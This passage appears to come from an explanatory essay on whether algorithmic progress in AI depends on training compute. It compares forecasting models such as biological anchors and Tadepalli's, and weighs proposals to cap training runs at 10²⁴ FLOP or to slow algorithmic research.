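Some evidence suggests that researchers respond this way. Academic groups work on methods for small budgets, and the one-GPU architecture searches and KataGo saved a lot of compute without relying on larger runs. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun also keep finding improvements at a fixed scale. None of this shows that progress under a fixed compute limit would be as fast as it has been at the frontier. The speedrun's progress of 60 percent a year is well below most frontier estimates, though far fewer people work on the speedrun.

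### What forecasting models assume

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly left out the link between training compute and algorithmic gains. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system. It assumed that better algorithms would reduce this amount at a given rate each year, so in the model, algorithms would keep improving at that rate even if compute stopped growing. The Epoch AI essay describes a different criticism by the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that the model's original median date of around 2050 may have been over a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

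In later models, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on research effort. According to Ho, these models assume either that research effort alone matters or that it works together with experiment compute, and none explicitly includes larger training runs as a source of software progress.

| Model | Role of experiment compute | Do algorithmic gains depend on training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, first version | Researchers can replace it if σ is above 1 | No |
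| Whitfill and Wu, second version | Researchers need near-frontier experiments | No, but larger training runs make experiments more expensive |
| Tadepalli | Left out | No |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, main model | One of several inputs to research | No |
| The same paper's extreme alternative | Left out | Yes, completely |

GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automates the economy, is mainly relevant to another bottleneck, the tasks that AI can't do. It assumes that tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. Tadepalli uses the same value for tasks within AI research, but the choice has little effect on the result because slow efficiency progress is usually the tighter limit.

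The *AI 2027* scenario relies on AI with better research taste than any human, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. Research taste is skill in choosing which ideas to pursue. A system with much better taste would learn more from each experiment, so it could partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute. But it could not make a scale-dependent technique worthwhile below its crossover compute.

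### Limits on training compute

Several proposals for slowing dangerous AI development would limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters note that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would soon undermine the cap, so they also propose restricting algorithmic research. They admit that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

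If most past progress depended on growing compute, the threefold rate is too high for a world that limits compute. At Forethought's rate for fixed compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months, so a system that now needs 100 times the permitted compute would come within the limit after about seven years, rather than four at the threefold rate. Without another discovery like the Transformer, the limit would stay effective much longer. The longer it stays effective, the weaker the case for restricting research.

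Barnett's data suggest that a limit of this kind would do little to stop researchers from finding new techniques. None of the 36 innovations took as much as 10²⁴ FLOP, even counting all the experiments in its original paper. The limit would mainly prevent people from using the techniques at the scale where they help most.

A long-standing limit on compute might also change what researchers look for. Barnett expects that strict limits could shift their attention to innovations that take less compute to develop and are more useful in small training runs. In that case, the limit would lose its effect sooner than the rate of algorithmic progress at fixed compute suggests.

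The opposite policy would let compute grow while holding back algorithms. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a proposal to increase the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Scale dependence makes this harder, because larger runs make good techniques more obvious. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a very clumsy version might now beat an LSTM 100-fold. Larger runs would also make it worthwhile to use techniques that nobody has had a reason to try, and a regulator would struggle to write rules against them in advance.
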